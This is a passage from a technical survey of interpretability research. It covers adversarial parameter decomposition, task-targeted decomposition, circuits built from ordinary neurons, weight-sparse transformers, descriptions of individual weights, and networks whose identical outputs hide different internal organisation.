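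Removing all the unneeded pieces together isn't a sufficient test of a decomposition, because a lookup table can pass it. For each training example, we could invent a piece that reproduces the network's output on that example, and mark it as the only one needed there. One extra piece, never marked as needed, would make the total equal the original weights. Keeping only the marked piece reproduces the network's outputs on the training examples, although the decomposition doesn't show how the network computes them. The test can detect this if it leaves some of the unmarked pieces on, because they disrupt the output.

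Random ablations can miss such faults. Suppose 100 pieces marked as unneeded each add 0.1 or −0.1 to an output, and these contributions cancel out. Removing exactly the 50 negative pieces changes the output by 5, but random ablation would almost never select that combination and typically changes the output by about 0.3.

*Adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues published in May 2026, therefore adds a search for damaging ablations. An optimiser adjusts the values of r to make the output as wrong as possible, while training adjusts the pieces and importances to keep it right. The optimiser can't weaken a piece with g = 1, so a piece that causes damage when removed has to receive a higher importance or change. The full training loss is

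L = 0.5 L_adversarial + 0.5 L_random + 0.0002 L_importance + 0.0001 L_frequency + 10⁷ L_remainder.

The first two terms use the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical, to measure how far the network's predictions move under adversarial and random ablation. L_importance is the penalty from SPD, and L_frequency is an extra penalty on pieces that the network needs often. The last term shrinks the part of the original weights that the pieces don't cover. VPD keeps this remainder as a separate part, so the total always equals the original weights exactly, but treats it as unneeded on every input.

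The adversary can also be too strong. In a network with superposition, unused mechanisms add small errors that normally cancel, as in the example of the 100 pieces. An unrestricted adversary could add up the errors of one sign and make a reasonable decomposition look bad. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore evaluate a decomposition by making the adversary use the same ablation settings for a whole batch of texts, so that it has to find faults that recur.

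### The pieces of a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split 24 matrices, with about 28 million weights in total, and left out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. VPD could use up to 38,912 pieces but used only 9,972. On average, the model needed 205 of these, about 2 per cent, at each token position.

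They ran the model with different pieces switched on and measured its loss. The last column gives the share of its original training computation that the model itself had used when it reached the same loss.

| Pieces switched on | Loss | Share of training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded pieces ablated at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
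| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Loss falls very slowly late in training, so even these small increases correspond to a large share of the training run. With only the pieces marked as needed, the model performs as it did about an eighth of the way through training, so a considerable part of what it learned lies outside the pieces that are supposed to explain each prediction.

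The decomposition also had limited resistance to the adversary. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. Longer searches therefore found more damaging combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues think much greater robustness is possible, but don't know how much a decomposition should have.

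The importance predictions come from a transformer whose published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It takes in the activations at every position, including later ones, which makes sense because a piece can affect later predictions. But the method therefore relies on a large uninterpreted network to determine which pieces count as needed.

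### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model and used them to replace all four MLP layers. With each method trained in its usual way, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did for the same number of active units, under each of three ways of counting those units. This comparison gives VPD an advantage because it trains on the model's final output, whereas transcoders normally train on each layer's output.

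When the transcoders were also trained on the final output, VPD no longer clearly outperformed them. The best per-layer transcoders raised the loss by 0.18 when each received the original model's activations, as in training. Transcoders trained this way raised it by 2.9 to 3.5 when they received activations already altered by the replacements in earlier layers. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in both settings, so it is less accurate than a transcoder used under its training conditions, but its accuracy depends much less on which activations it receives.

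VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the usual number, and VPD used 6,500 to 7,000 each time. (This counts pieces active at least once in a million tokens, a different criterion from the one used for the figure of 9,972.) The transcoders used nearly all their available features. A transcoder can add a narrower feature and leave it off elsewhere, but VPD's pieces have to work even when any of the unneeded ones are switched on. If two pieces each performed the same computation in full, having both on would double its effect.

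A second test of splitting is less convincing. In a small per-layer transcoder, 57 per cent of features had more than one close match in a larger transcoder, compared with 2.7 per cent of pieces in the equivalent VPD test. But VPD's pieces often have no close match in another run, which would also produce a low figure.

To compare how easy the units were to interpret, the researchers showed a language model several texts that activate a unit and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. The model did about as well with VPD's pieces as with ordinary transcoder features, once the researchers stopped counting importances below 0.1 as active.

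### Tracing one prediction

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the pieces behind this prediction in two ways, one of which was to keep as few pieces as possible while requiring those left to predict "her". This left six pieces in two pathways. One pathway uses attention in the last layer to carry information about femaleness from "princess" to the position of "lost". The other responds to the verb "lost" and promotes pronouns.

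With only these six pieces, the probability of "her" was 0.895. This was higher than in the full model, which suggests that some of the omitted pieces favour other words. When an adversary could switch the omitted pieces partly back on, the probability fell below 0.0005.

The second search also required the prediction to survive random and adversarial ablation. It kept 150 pieces, and adversarial ablation could lower the probability only to 0.443. The two pathways were still the strongest, but the other pieces evidently matter too, and the researchers didn't try to explain them all. For "The prince lost his crown", the same search kept 160 pieces, including 95 of the earlier 150 but not those that carry femaleness.

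This result matters for other ways of finding circuits, because a handful of parts can be sufficient for an output and make sense to an analyst while leaving out most of the computation. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem wherever researchers select parts of a network by ablation without an adversary.

### What the losses charge for a shared piece

The neuron for car parts and cat legs, discussed earlier with Clancy's proposal, is a test case for whether these methods would separate two meanings. Its weights for wheel, window, fur and paw can be treated as a single rank-one piece or split into two, one for wheel and window and the other for fur and paw. When only a car is present, the fur and paw piece receives zeros and isn't needed, so both divisions meet the ablation requirement.

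Suppose a batch contains 100 cars and 100 cat legs, never together, and every importance is either 0 or 1. One shared piece would be needed 200 times, while two separate pieces would be needed 100 times each. SPD's importance penalty is 200 either way, so it does not favour splitting the neuron.

VPD's frequency penalty was designed for this problem. For a piece with a total importance of s in the batch, the penalty is s × log₂(1 + s), which grows slightly faster than s. VPD gives it half the weight of the importance penalty.

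| Division of the weights | Importance penalty | Frequency penalty | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared piece | 200 | 1,530 | 965 |
| Two separate pieces | 200 | 1,332 | 866 |

Splitting the neuron therefore lowers VPD's penalty, but only by about 10 per cent. The reduction is smaller when one meaning is rare. With 190 cars and 10 cat legs, the frequency penalty falls by 56 instead of 199. If both meanings are so rare that they never occur in the same batch, the two options again have the same penalty.

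The problem arises only when two pieces add up to another rank-one piece, which requires them to read or write along the same line. Two neighbouring features in the toy network can't share a piece because their weight vectors lie along different lines. If two features had opposite vectors, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0), a single piece could serve both, with a positive activation for one and a negative one for the other. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where the sign of a piece's activation separated two unrelated roles.

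The penalty reduces such sharing but doesn't eliminate it. One piece in the "princess" pathway responds to female names and text about women, but also to various other contexts, perhaps mainly scientific ones. Bushnaq and colleagues advise that giving the frequency penalty too little weight tends to produce fewer, more polysemantic pieces, so the number of meanings per piece depends partly on the weight chosen. They also aren't confident that their form of the penalty is the best one.

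The penalty can also split a neuron that has one meaning. In Clancy's account, the robot neuron for five dangers has a single meaning, "back away". If each danger occurs 40 times and never with another, the frequency penalty is 1,530 for one shared piece and 1,072 in total for five separate pieces. VPD's penalty favours splitting this neuron even more than the one for cars and cat legs, because it depends on when the network needs a piece, not on whether the piece's uses have the same meaning.

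### Decomposing only what a task needs

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of computation, and an analyst may care about only one of its abilities. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, July 2026) introduced a version of decomposition for chosen *target* inputs. Small pieces must account for the model's outputs on these inputs, while one large remainder in each weight matrix holds everything else.

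The target inputs activate only some directions in the model, so pieces trained on them alone could do anything in the other directions and disrupt the model's behaviour on unrelated text. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore also train on ordinary text, where the remainder always stays on. On target inputs, an adversary ablates the remainder, so the pieces have to work without it. The importance penalty applies to both kinds of text, which discourages pieces from becoming active where the model doesn't need them.

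They used this method on the same four-layer model to find the pieces that process CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7 per cent as much computation as the full decomposition and gave 1,638 pieces instead of 9,972. A model made of these pieces alone had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language tested. On English text, it often just predicted "the".

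Many of these pieces are also used for other kinds of text, so removing all 1,638 would affect more than CSS. Some are more specific, such as one that responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing these more specific pieces damaged the model's predictions on CSS and left its predictions on other languages nearly unchanged.

A stricter test used a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. The model completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd", the usual abbreviations for two Python libraries. Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped the output directions of two pairs of pieces, one pair in attention and one in an MLP layer, and rescaled them. The model then completed each line with the other library's abbreviation, while its predictions on most other text barely changed. Training had not rewarded the pieces for supporting such a swap, so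 this is good evidence that they capture how the model stores these associations. Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that this is an easy case, because both sequences are short and memorised.

### Whether the pieces are the network's own units

If these pieces were a network's only true units, separate runs should find the same ones. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each piece to its nearest counterpart in a run with a different random starting point. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the directions that pieces read and 0.48 for those they write, compared with about 0.13 for untrained pieces. Ordinary per-layer transcoders scored 0.81. Transcoders trained on the final output, as VPD is, scored 0.44, so the training target may explain much of the difference. Vigouroux and Sharkey found strong agreement between two runs on the numpy and pandas prompts, but that task is much narrower.

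Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. Their results could also mean that the method hasn't yet found the right one. Either way, the pieces found so far fail the uniqueness test that Leask and colleagues applied to sparse autoencoders.

The pieces also depend on the data. Suppose that features 1 and 2 of the toy network, with weight vectors w₁ and w₂, always occur together and with equal strength. Their weights can be split into one piece that reads the average of the two features and writes w₁ + w₂, and a second that reads their difference. These pieces still add up to the original weights, but the difference is always zero, so an input containing the features needs only the first piece. The penalties are therefore lower for this split than for one piece per feature, although the network hasn't changed. If the features later occur separately,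 an input with only one of them needs both pieces.

Mechanisms that are always active pose a related problem. Suppose a network always needs two pieces, one that copies the first coordinate of a vector and one that copies the second. Two pieces that copy the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) would add up to the same matrix, and the network would always need both of those too. The penalties can't favour either pair, so the choice of axes is as arbitrary as in a layer without a nonlinearity.

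VPD can still find a mechanism that is almost always active if few others in the same layer are too. In the second layer of the language model, one piece helps compute the attention queries and another helps compute the keys they are matched against. The first is necessary on 96.7 per cent of tokens and the second on 99.8 per cent, and together they direct attention to recent tokens across several of the layer's attention heads. VPD's developers cite this pair in response to the objection that their method works only for rarely used mechanisms. They concede that it would struggle to separate many circuits in one layer that all operate on every token. They think this becomes much more manageable when the circuits are no longer active on almost every token, unless they are always active together.

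The decomposition may miss redundant mechanisms altogether. If either of two mechanisms is enough to produce an output, the importance penalty favours marking only one as needed, even when the network uses both. Vigouroux and Sharkey think this could be worse in the targeted version, where the remainder can absorb the unmarked one.

The compute required has so far kept these tests to small models. Decomposing the four-layer model took about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the model was trained on, and each step also ran an importance network much larger than the model. VPD's developers consider the approach more or less ready for models that people care about. Vigouroux and Sharkey estimate that decomposing the largest current models would require scaling up by several orders of magnitude, with no known mechanisms to check the results against.

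## Circuits built from ordinary neurons

Transcoders and parameter decomposition require a long training run before they produce units to study, whereas a model's neurons are available immediately. Most researchers who trace circuits had not used neurons because they expected each concept to be spread across too many of them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this expectation in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and found that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features.

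### How to score a circuit

A circuit here is a set of units and the connections between them. A neuron counts as a separate unit at each token position. To test a circuit, Arora and colleagues leave its units unchanged and replace the activation of each unit outside the circuit with that unit's average activation over a dataset. This procedure is called mean ablation.

Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. Each example is a pair of sentence openings that need different verb forms, such as "The parents" (are) and "The parent" (is). Some openings have other words between the subject and the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like" (does). For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers used 300 pairs to choose a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it.

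The model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. Let m be the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. Then

faithfulness = [m(circuit only) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

completeness = [m(everything except the circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)].

"Nothing" means that every unit is set to its average activation, and each difference is averaged over the test examples. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it can perform the whole task alone, and a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model can't perform the task without it.

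Suppose m is 5 for the whole model and 1 with everything ablated. If m is 4.6 with only the circuit left, faithfulness is 3.6 / 4 = 0.9. If m is 1.2 with only the circuit ablated, completeness is 0.2 / 4 = 0.05.

These scores measure only how well the circuit accounts for the choice between two verb forms. The averages come from similar sentences, so an ablated neuron still carries whatever those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The circuit could also score 1 for faithfulness while making an unrelated word more likely than either verb form.

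### Two changes that made the circuits smaller

The first change was in which activations counted as neurons. Earlier comparisons with SAEs had often used the entries of an MLP layer's output. Arora and colleagues used the activations before the layer's last matrix, W₂, and got similar scores with circuits about a hundredth of the size of those built from MLP outputs. They suggest this is because those activations have a privileged basis and the layer's output doesn't. The earlier comparisons had therefore tested SAEs against a weak baseline, similar to the positions in BERT's output vector that Bolukbasi and colleagues called neurons.

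The second change was a better way of choosing neurons. Arora and colleagues gave each neuron an attribution score and kept the highest-scoring ones. They began with *integrated gradients*, which moves a neuron's activation in small steps from its value on one sentence of a pair to its value on the other. The method measures how sensitive m is to the activation at each step, then multiplies the average sensitivity by the total change in activation. With this method, circuits built from neurons still had to be somewhat larger than those built from SAE features.

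They then switched to *RelP*, which needs one backward pass through the network instead of ten. For an activation v, the score is

score(v) = Δv × ∂m/∂v,

where Δv is the difference in v between the two sentences. The derivative comes from a simplified copy of the model that treats several changing quantities as constants: the attention patterns, the rescaling factors and part of the nonlinearity in each neuron.

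RelP needs one more correction for gated neurons. The neuron described earlier, with a gate value of 2 and a linear input of 3, has an activation of 0.88 × 2 × 3 = 5.28. RelP holds the factor 0.88 constant, so multiplying the gate value by the derivative of the activation with respect to it gives 2 × (0.88 × 3) = 5.28. The same calculation for the linear input also gives 5.28. The two contributions add up to twice the activation, so RelP halves each one.

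About 200 neurons chosen with RelP were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, on average over the four sentence patterns. This matched the result for SAE features. The researchers used the simplified copy only to choose the neurons and ran the tests on the original model, so the copy's approximations can't have inflated the result.

On a separate benchmark, where the units are whole attention heads and MLP layers, RelP did no better than a simpler gradient method. Both had an average error of 0.08.

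### How far the result extends

Matching sentence pairs are hard to write for most behaviours, so Arora and colleagues repeated the selection with only one sentence from each pair, measuring each activation against zero. Circuits built from neurons were again smaller than those built from the other model parts they tried, and RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients.

The results were similar in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Measuring neurons before the output projection again made the circuits about 100 times smaller, which brought them close in size to circuits built from SAE features. For the smaller model, this held whether the SAE had about 16,000 or 65,000 features.

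A list of 200 neurons also doesn't show how they work together. To study this, Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and removed the weakest links between them. They had to keep about 100,000 links for a faithfulness above 80 per cent, which is far too many to read one by one.

The comparison covers only SAEs, so it doesn't show that neurons do as well as transcoders. But neurons have an advantage over both because they leave no reconstruction error in the circuit. Arora and colleagues reasonably conclude that anyone who proposes a new kind of learned feature should compare it with neurons first.

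### From Dallas to Austin

A model can answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" by first identifying the state as Texas and then retrieving the capital of Texas. Researchers at Anthropic had already traced these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 questions of this kind.

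For the Dallas question, RelP selected 257 neurons. The researchers then picked 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The same six groups had appeared in the Anthropic study, which used a different model and different units.

Multiplying each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, as expected if those neurons supply the intermediate step.

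Neuron 8079 in layer 23, part of the "say a capital" group, has a negative activation when the model is about to name a state capital. By scaling this activation, Arora and colleagues switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions in the dataset, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

The steering results support the account of the six groups, but that account leaves out most of the circuit. The 23 neurons are 9 per cent of those RelP selected, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions fitted. The researchers had also removed by hand 12 neurons that appeared in every circuit at many token positions. This is sensible for finding what is specific to this task, but it makes the circuit look tidier than it is.

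### A small circuit doesn't need neurons with one meaning

Arora and colleagues' results are good evidence that a few neurons can be enough for a behaviour on a given set of inputs, but each of those neurons may have a different meaning on other inputs. For example, ResNet-50's neuron for lipstick and wild boar might work well in a circuit that distinguishes lipsticks from chairs, because the test would include no boars.

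The Dallas circuit may contain neurons that help to produce "Austin" here without representing Dallas or Austin in other contexts. According to the automatic descriptions, one of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. A neuron in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un".

Addition is a clearer case. Arora and colleagues gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose contribution depended on the last digit of the answer. They found at least one for every digit. Neuron 10677 in layer 21 almost perfectly separated sums ending in 1 from the rest (AUROC 0.999). It contributed through its negative activations, but the description of those activations concerns the word "and" before lists.

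The automatic descriptions may be too narrow in some of these cases. Neuron 10436 in layer 28 contributes to sums ending in 7, but its description mentions years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts about American presidents. "A number ending in 7" would cover both uses. No such simple phrase covers the two uses of neuron 10677.

Some neurons also have different triggers for positive and negative activations. In the agreement circuit, neuron 11158 in layer 30 has positive activations on the English word "it" and negative ones on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Neuron 4140 in layer 17, by contrast, has positive activations on plural nouns in several languages, which fits its role in agreement. Both interpretations are based on top activating examples, so they don't rule out other triggers.

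Arora and colleagues define a circuit so that both its units and the connections between them can depend on the input, and in the capitals study they traced a new circuit for every question. They don't claim that their neurons have fixed meanings. They therefore answer the objection that neuron circuits are too large, but not the objection that neurons are polysemantic.

### Models trained with few connections

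Another approach is to train a model whose neurons are easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code. They forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest ones in each matrix after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many others.

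The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. To find the circuit for each task, they used an optimiser to switch off as many units as possible while keeping the task loss low. They fixed each switched-off unit at its average activation over the training data. For the same accuracy, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary, *dense* model with the same overall loss.

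In one task the model has to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works in three steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read the opening mark. Together they produce one signal that is positive for either kind of mark, and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark from later positions in the text.
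3. The head copies the second signal to the current position, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

This circuit is the same for every prompt in the task. Leo Gao (2025), in a forum post also titled *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, calls such circuits global, as opposed to circuits that vary with the input. But they are global only within the task. The circuit's two neurons and the parts of the attention head it uses have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which it needs 9. When Gao and colleagues checked its units on the whole training distribution, some had exactly one meaning and others didn't.

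Their best evidence comes from a task in which the model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another. According to the circuit, an attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and the model treats a high average as a sign of nesting. If each open bracket counts as 1, a nested list has an average of 2/10 after ten tokens but only 2/100 after a hundred, so the model should fail on long nested lists. The circuit also predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment could make the model close a flat list with two brackets. The complete model made both mistakes, and nobody had used either one to find the circuit.

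Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, so nobody is likely to build a leading model this way. They also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model, with linear maps to translate between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. Gao and colleagues describe this work as preliminary.

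### Circuits that the pruning may have created

A researcher who replicated the main results in February 2026 argued that such circuits can be easy to understand and still misrepresent the model. Small sparse models trained on simple stories again had smaller circuits than a dense model on most tasks, but the researcher found problems when comparing the circuits with the complete models.

After a phrase about a person, the model normally continues with "he" or "she". As a test, the researcher used the pruning method to search for a circuit that did a nonsense task, outputting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The method found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The nonsense circuit was harder to find than the one for the real pronoun task, which needed about 10 units. But there was no reason for the model to have learned the nonsense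 task, so the pruning had assembled a new behaviour from parts already in the model.

Some units also played different roles in the pruned circuit and the complete model. One unit had negative activations on female names in the circuit but positive activations on male names in the complete model, so a description based on the circuit alone would have been wrong about the model.

A third test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged", where the next word should be "him". The prompts used for pruning always named one man and one woman, so a circuit could predict the pronoun either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. When both names had the same gender, the complete model still gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent. Many of the pruned circuits gave it almost none, so they evidently relied on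 the second name instead of the first.

These experiments set the removed units' activations to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to averages. The researcher acknowledged that averages might have given more faithful circuits. The criticism also concerns the pruning, not the sparse training, so it doesn't undermine the test with long lists, which Gao and colleagues ran on the complete model.

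Arora and colleagues' method should be less prone to this problem because it ranks neurons by attribution rather than searching for the combination with the lowest loss. But neither they nor Gao and colleagues used adversarial ablation, so both could have missed damaging combinations of the units they left out.

### A description for a single weight

If a sparse model's circuits depend on the task, an analyst might look for a smaller unit that can be understood across all tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) try to describe single weights, which are close to what Clancy calls base inouts, the smallest mappings he allows. Their descriptions cover when a weight matters, meaning the places in a text where removing it changes the model's predictions.

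To describe a weight, researchers set it to zero and measure how much the prediction changes at every token. They collect the positions that account for 90 per cent of the total change and show them to a language model, with eight tokens of context on either side. The language model writes 100 short Python functions that return true where the weight should matter and false elsewhere, and the best one becomes the weight's description.

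To score a function, the researchers remove the weight everywhere and then restore it only where the function is true:

recovery = 1 − (L_true − L₀) / (L_removed − L₀)

L₀ is the original model's loss, L_removed is the loss without the weight, and L_true is the loss with the weight restored where the function is true. The *inverse* uses the same formula but restores the weight only where the function is false. The final score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse.

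Suppose the loss is 2.3400 originally and 2.3410 without the weight. Restoring the weight only where the function is true brings the loss down to 2.3401, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else instead gives 2.3408, so the inverse is 0.2. The score is 0.8, which passes the threshold of 0.75.

A function that is always true would have perfect recovery and its inverse would have a recovery of 0, so neither result would show that the function is trivial. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore reject any function that is true at more than half of all positions. A function that picks 40 per cent of positions at random would recover about 40 per cent of the effect and score about 0.4, well below the threshold.

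They tested weights from MLP layers in four models: Gao and colleagues' sparse model, a sparse and a dense model from the February replication, and the dense Pythia model with 70 million parameters. The table gives the share of non-zero weights that passed. In the strictest test, a weight had to score reliably well on average across ten samples of new text.

| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Ten new samples |
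|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim summarise the result for sparse models as 12 to 31 per cent, which falls between the last two columns and matches neither, so the detailed figures are safer to use. By any of those figures, most of the non-zero weights have no description that passes, but sparse models do far better than dense ones. The shares also depend on which language model writes the functions. Changing it moved them by up to about 30 percentage points, although the four models stayed in the same order.

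The successful descriptions can divide a neuron's role more finely than its activations do. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and has nine non-zero input weights, each with its own description. Some weights matter for single digits and others for numbers with two or three digits. These are narrower cases of one concept, unlike lipstick and wild boar, which are unrelated.

One neuron in the story model is most active on verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced". Six of its input weights respond to such verbs and raise its activation, while three others respond to words such as "thought" and "believed" and lower it. These three help keep the neuron specific to speech, an effect that an analyst could not see from its top activating examples.

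Whether a weight counts as describable also depends on the language of the descriptions. One weight in the circuit for quotation marks matters while a string is still open. The best Python function for it scored −0.98 when the functions could check only the current token, and 0.83 when they could also check the eight tokens before it. Some weights that failed may also have a simple role that a short Python function can't express, such as responding to any mention of a person.

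Even a description with a perfect score does not explain what the weight does. For example, one weight in the Python model matters at the words "import" and "from", and its description recovers all of its effect. But the description does not indicate which predictions the weight makes more likely at those words.

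## Networks with the same outputs and different internals

A difficulty with defining representation by input-output mappings is that two networks can give the same output for every input while their neurons do different things. A small change to a network's weights can be enough to produce such a pair.

### Rescaling and rotation

The neuron from the first section has weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. For the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, its activation is 0.666. If the next layer multiplies this by 2, the neuron contributes 1.332. If we then multiply the input weights and the bias (here 0) by 10 and divide the output weight by 10, to 0.2, the activation rises to 6.66 but the contribution is still 1.332. The contribution stays the same for every input because ReLU(10z) = 10 × ReLU(z), and any other positive factor would work too. Swish doesn't have this property, so in a gated neuron we have to leave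 the gate weights unchanged, but we can still multiply w_in by 10 and divide w_out by 10.

The rescaled neuron has the same top activating examples, and setting it to zero has the same effect as before. Steering has a different effect, because adding 1 to the activation now changes the contribution by 0.2 instead of 2.

Rotation between two linear layers alters more, since it can change every coordinate, as the first section showed, but the output stays the same if the next weights undo it. Suppose the first layer copies two inputs into two hidden units, so that h = (x₁, x₂), and the second computes 3h₁ + h₂. After a 45-degree rotation, the hidden units are 0.71(x₁ − x₂) and 0.71(x₁ + x₂), and the second layer computes 1.41h₁ + 2.83h₂. Both networks output 3x₁ + x₂.

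Ablating the same hidden unit affects the two networks differently. For the input (1, 0), both networks output 3. Setting the first hidden unit to zero lowers the output to 0 in the original network and to 2 in the rotated one. In a layer like this, the effect of ablating a neuron therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. Parameter components avoid this problem because they rotate with the layer. Removing the component that reads x₁ leaves an output of x₂ in both networks.

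A nonlinearity after each layer removes much of this freedom. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that if two networks' activations match up to a linear map in adjacent layers, their individual neurons must match too, apart from order and scale. The proof assumes that the task is hard enough and that the networks make real use of their nonlinearities. But two networks with the same outputs may have activations that no linear map can match.

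### Two drawings of one skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of networks that draw the same picture but seem to differ in more than their coordinates. Each network receives a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Running the network at every position produces a picture of its whole mapping, and plotting a hidden neuron's activation at every position produces a picture of that neuron.

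The first network of each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked the ones they liked. An evolutionary algorithm then altered the networks that had generated those pictures to make the next generation. The algorithm started with small networks and occasionally added neurons and connections. Among the ancestors of one picture, a skull, symmetry appeared long before anything like a face, and a face appeared before the skull.

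To make the second network, Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved one in ordinary layers without changing its computation. They then replaced its weights with random ones and used gradient descent to train it on the colours of the evolved picture. After 100,000 steps, the two networks produced skulls that looked the same.

The neurons in the two networks do not match. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists in later ones, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, most neurons show irregular patchworks, and the two halves of the face match only in the output layer.

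Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight controlled the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the skull and nearly always broke its symmetry. In a second pair of networks, which drew an apple, one weight in the evolved network swung the stem from side to side. In the trained network, a weight that changed the apple's size also changed the stem.

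*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* calls the trained networks' organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate mechanisms do a job that one could do, such as drawing both halves of a symmetrical face. It is entangled because a mechanism for one feature also affects features that should be independent of it. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*.

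Neither of the simple changes described above seems to explain the contrast. Rescaling a neuron in a ReLU network only changes how far a weight has to move to produce a given picture. A rotation could hide orderly directions, so Kumar and colleagues replotted the trained network along the axes on which its activations varied most, but the patterns became only slightly more orderly. They also changed columns of weights in random directions, which is equivalent to changing one weight after a random rotation. The evolved skull still changed in orderly ways, while the trained one still became disordered. Networks trained with only ReLU neurons were disordered too.

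This is good evidence that a network's overall mapping doesn't determine how its parts are organised. It says less about how often training produces disorder. The study covers three pictures, and the researchers judged order by eye and not with a score. (They chose the printed examples to show both kinds of network at their best, and published the full set.)

Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. They take this as clear evidence that the model used different procedures for the two sums, but a single adding procedure could also fail if it received worse information about the animals. GPT-4 doesn't make the mistake, but as the two skulls show, we can't tell from correct outputs whether its internals are any more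 unified.

Gradient descent can also produce more orderly neurons. In *Are UFOs Real?*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the original study, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the first one's activations, and rewarded the first network for making them easy to compress. The first network drew almost the same butterfly as one trained in the ordinary way, but its neurons followed the butterfly's symmetry more closely. This closer match mainly shows that the reward worked, since the training rewarded regular patterns.

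A second experiment gives a reason to want such regularity. A small transformer learned division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96. With the extra reward, the typical run reached 99 per cent accuracy on unseen problems in about a twelfth as many steps as without it.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

The skulls came from two sets of weights, but a single set can also have many explanations that pass the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. The network computes exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one input is true, and is small enough that the researchers could check every possible circuit.

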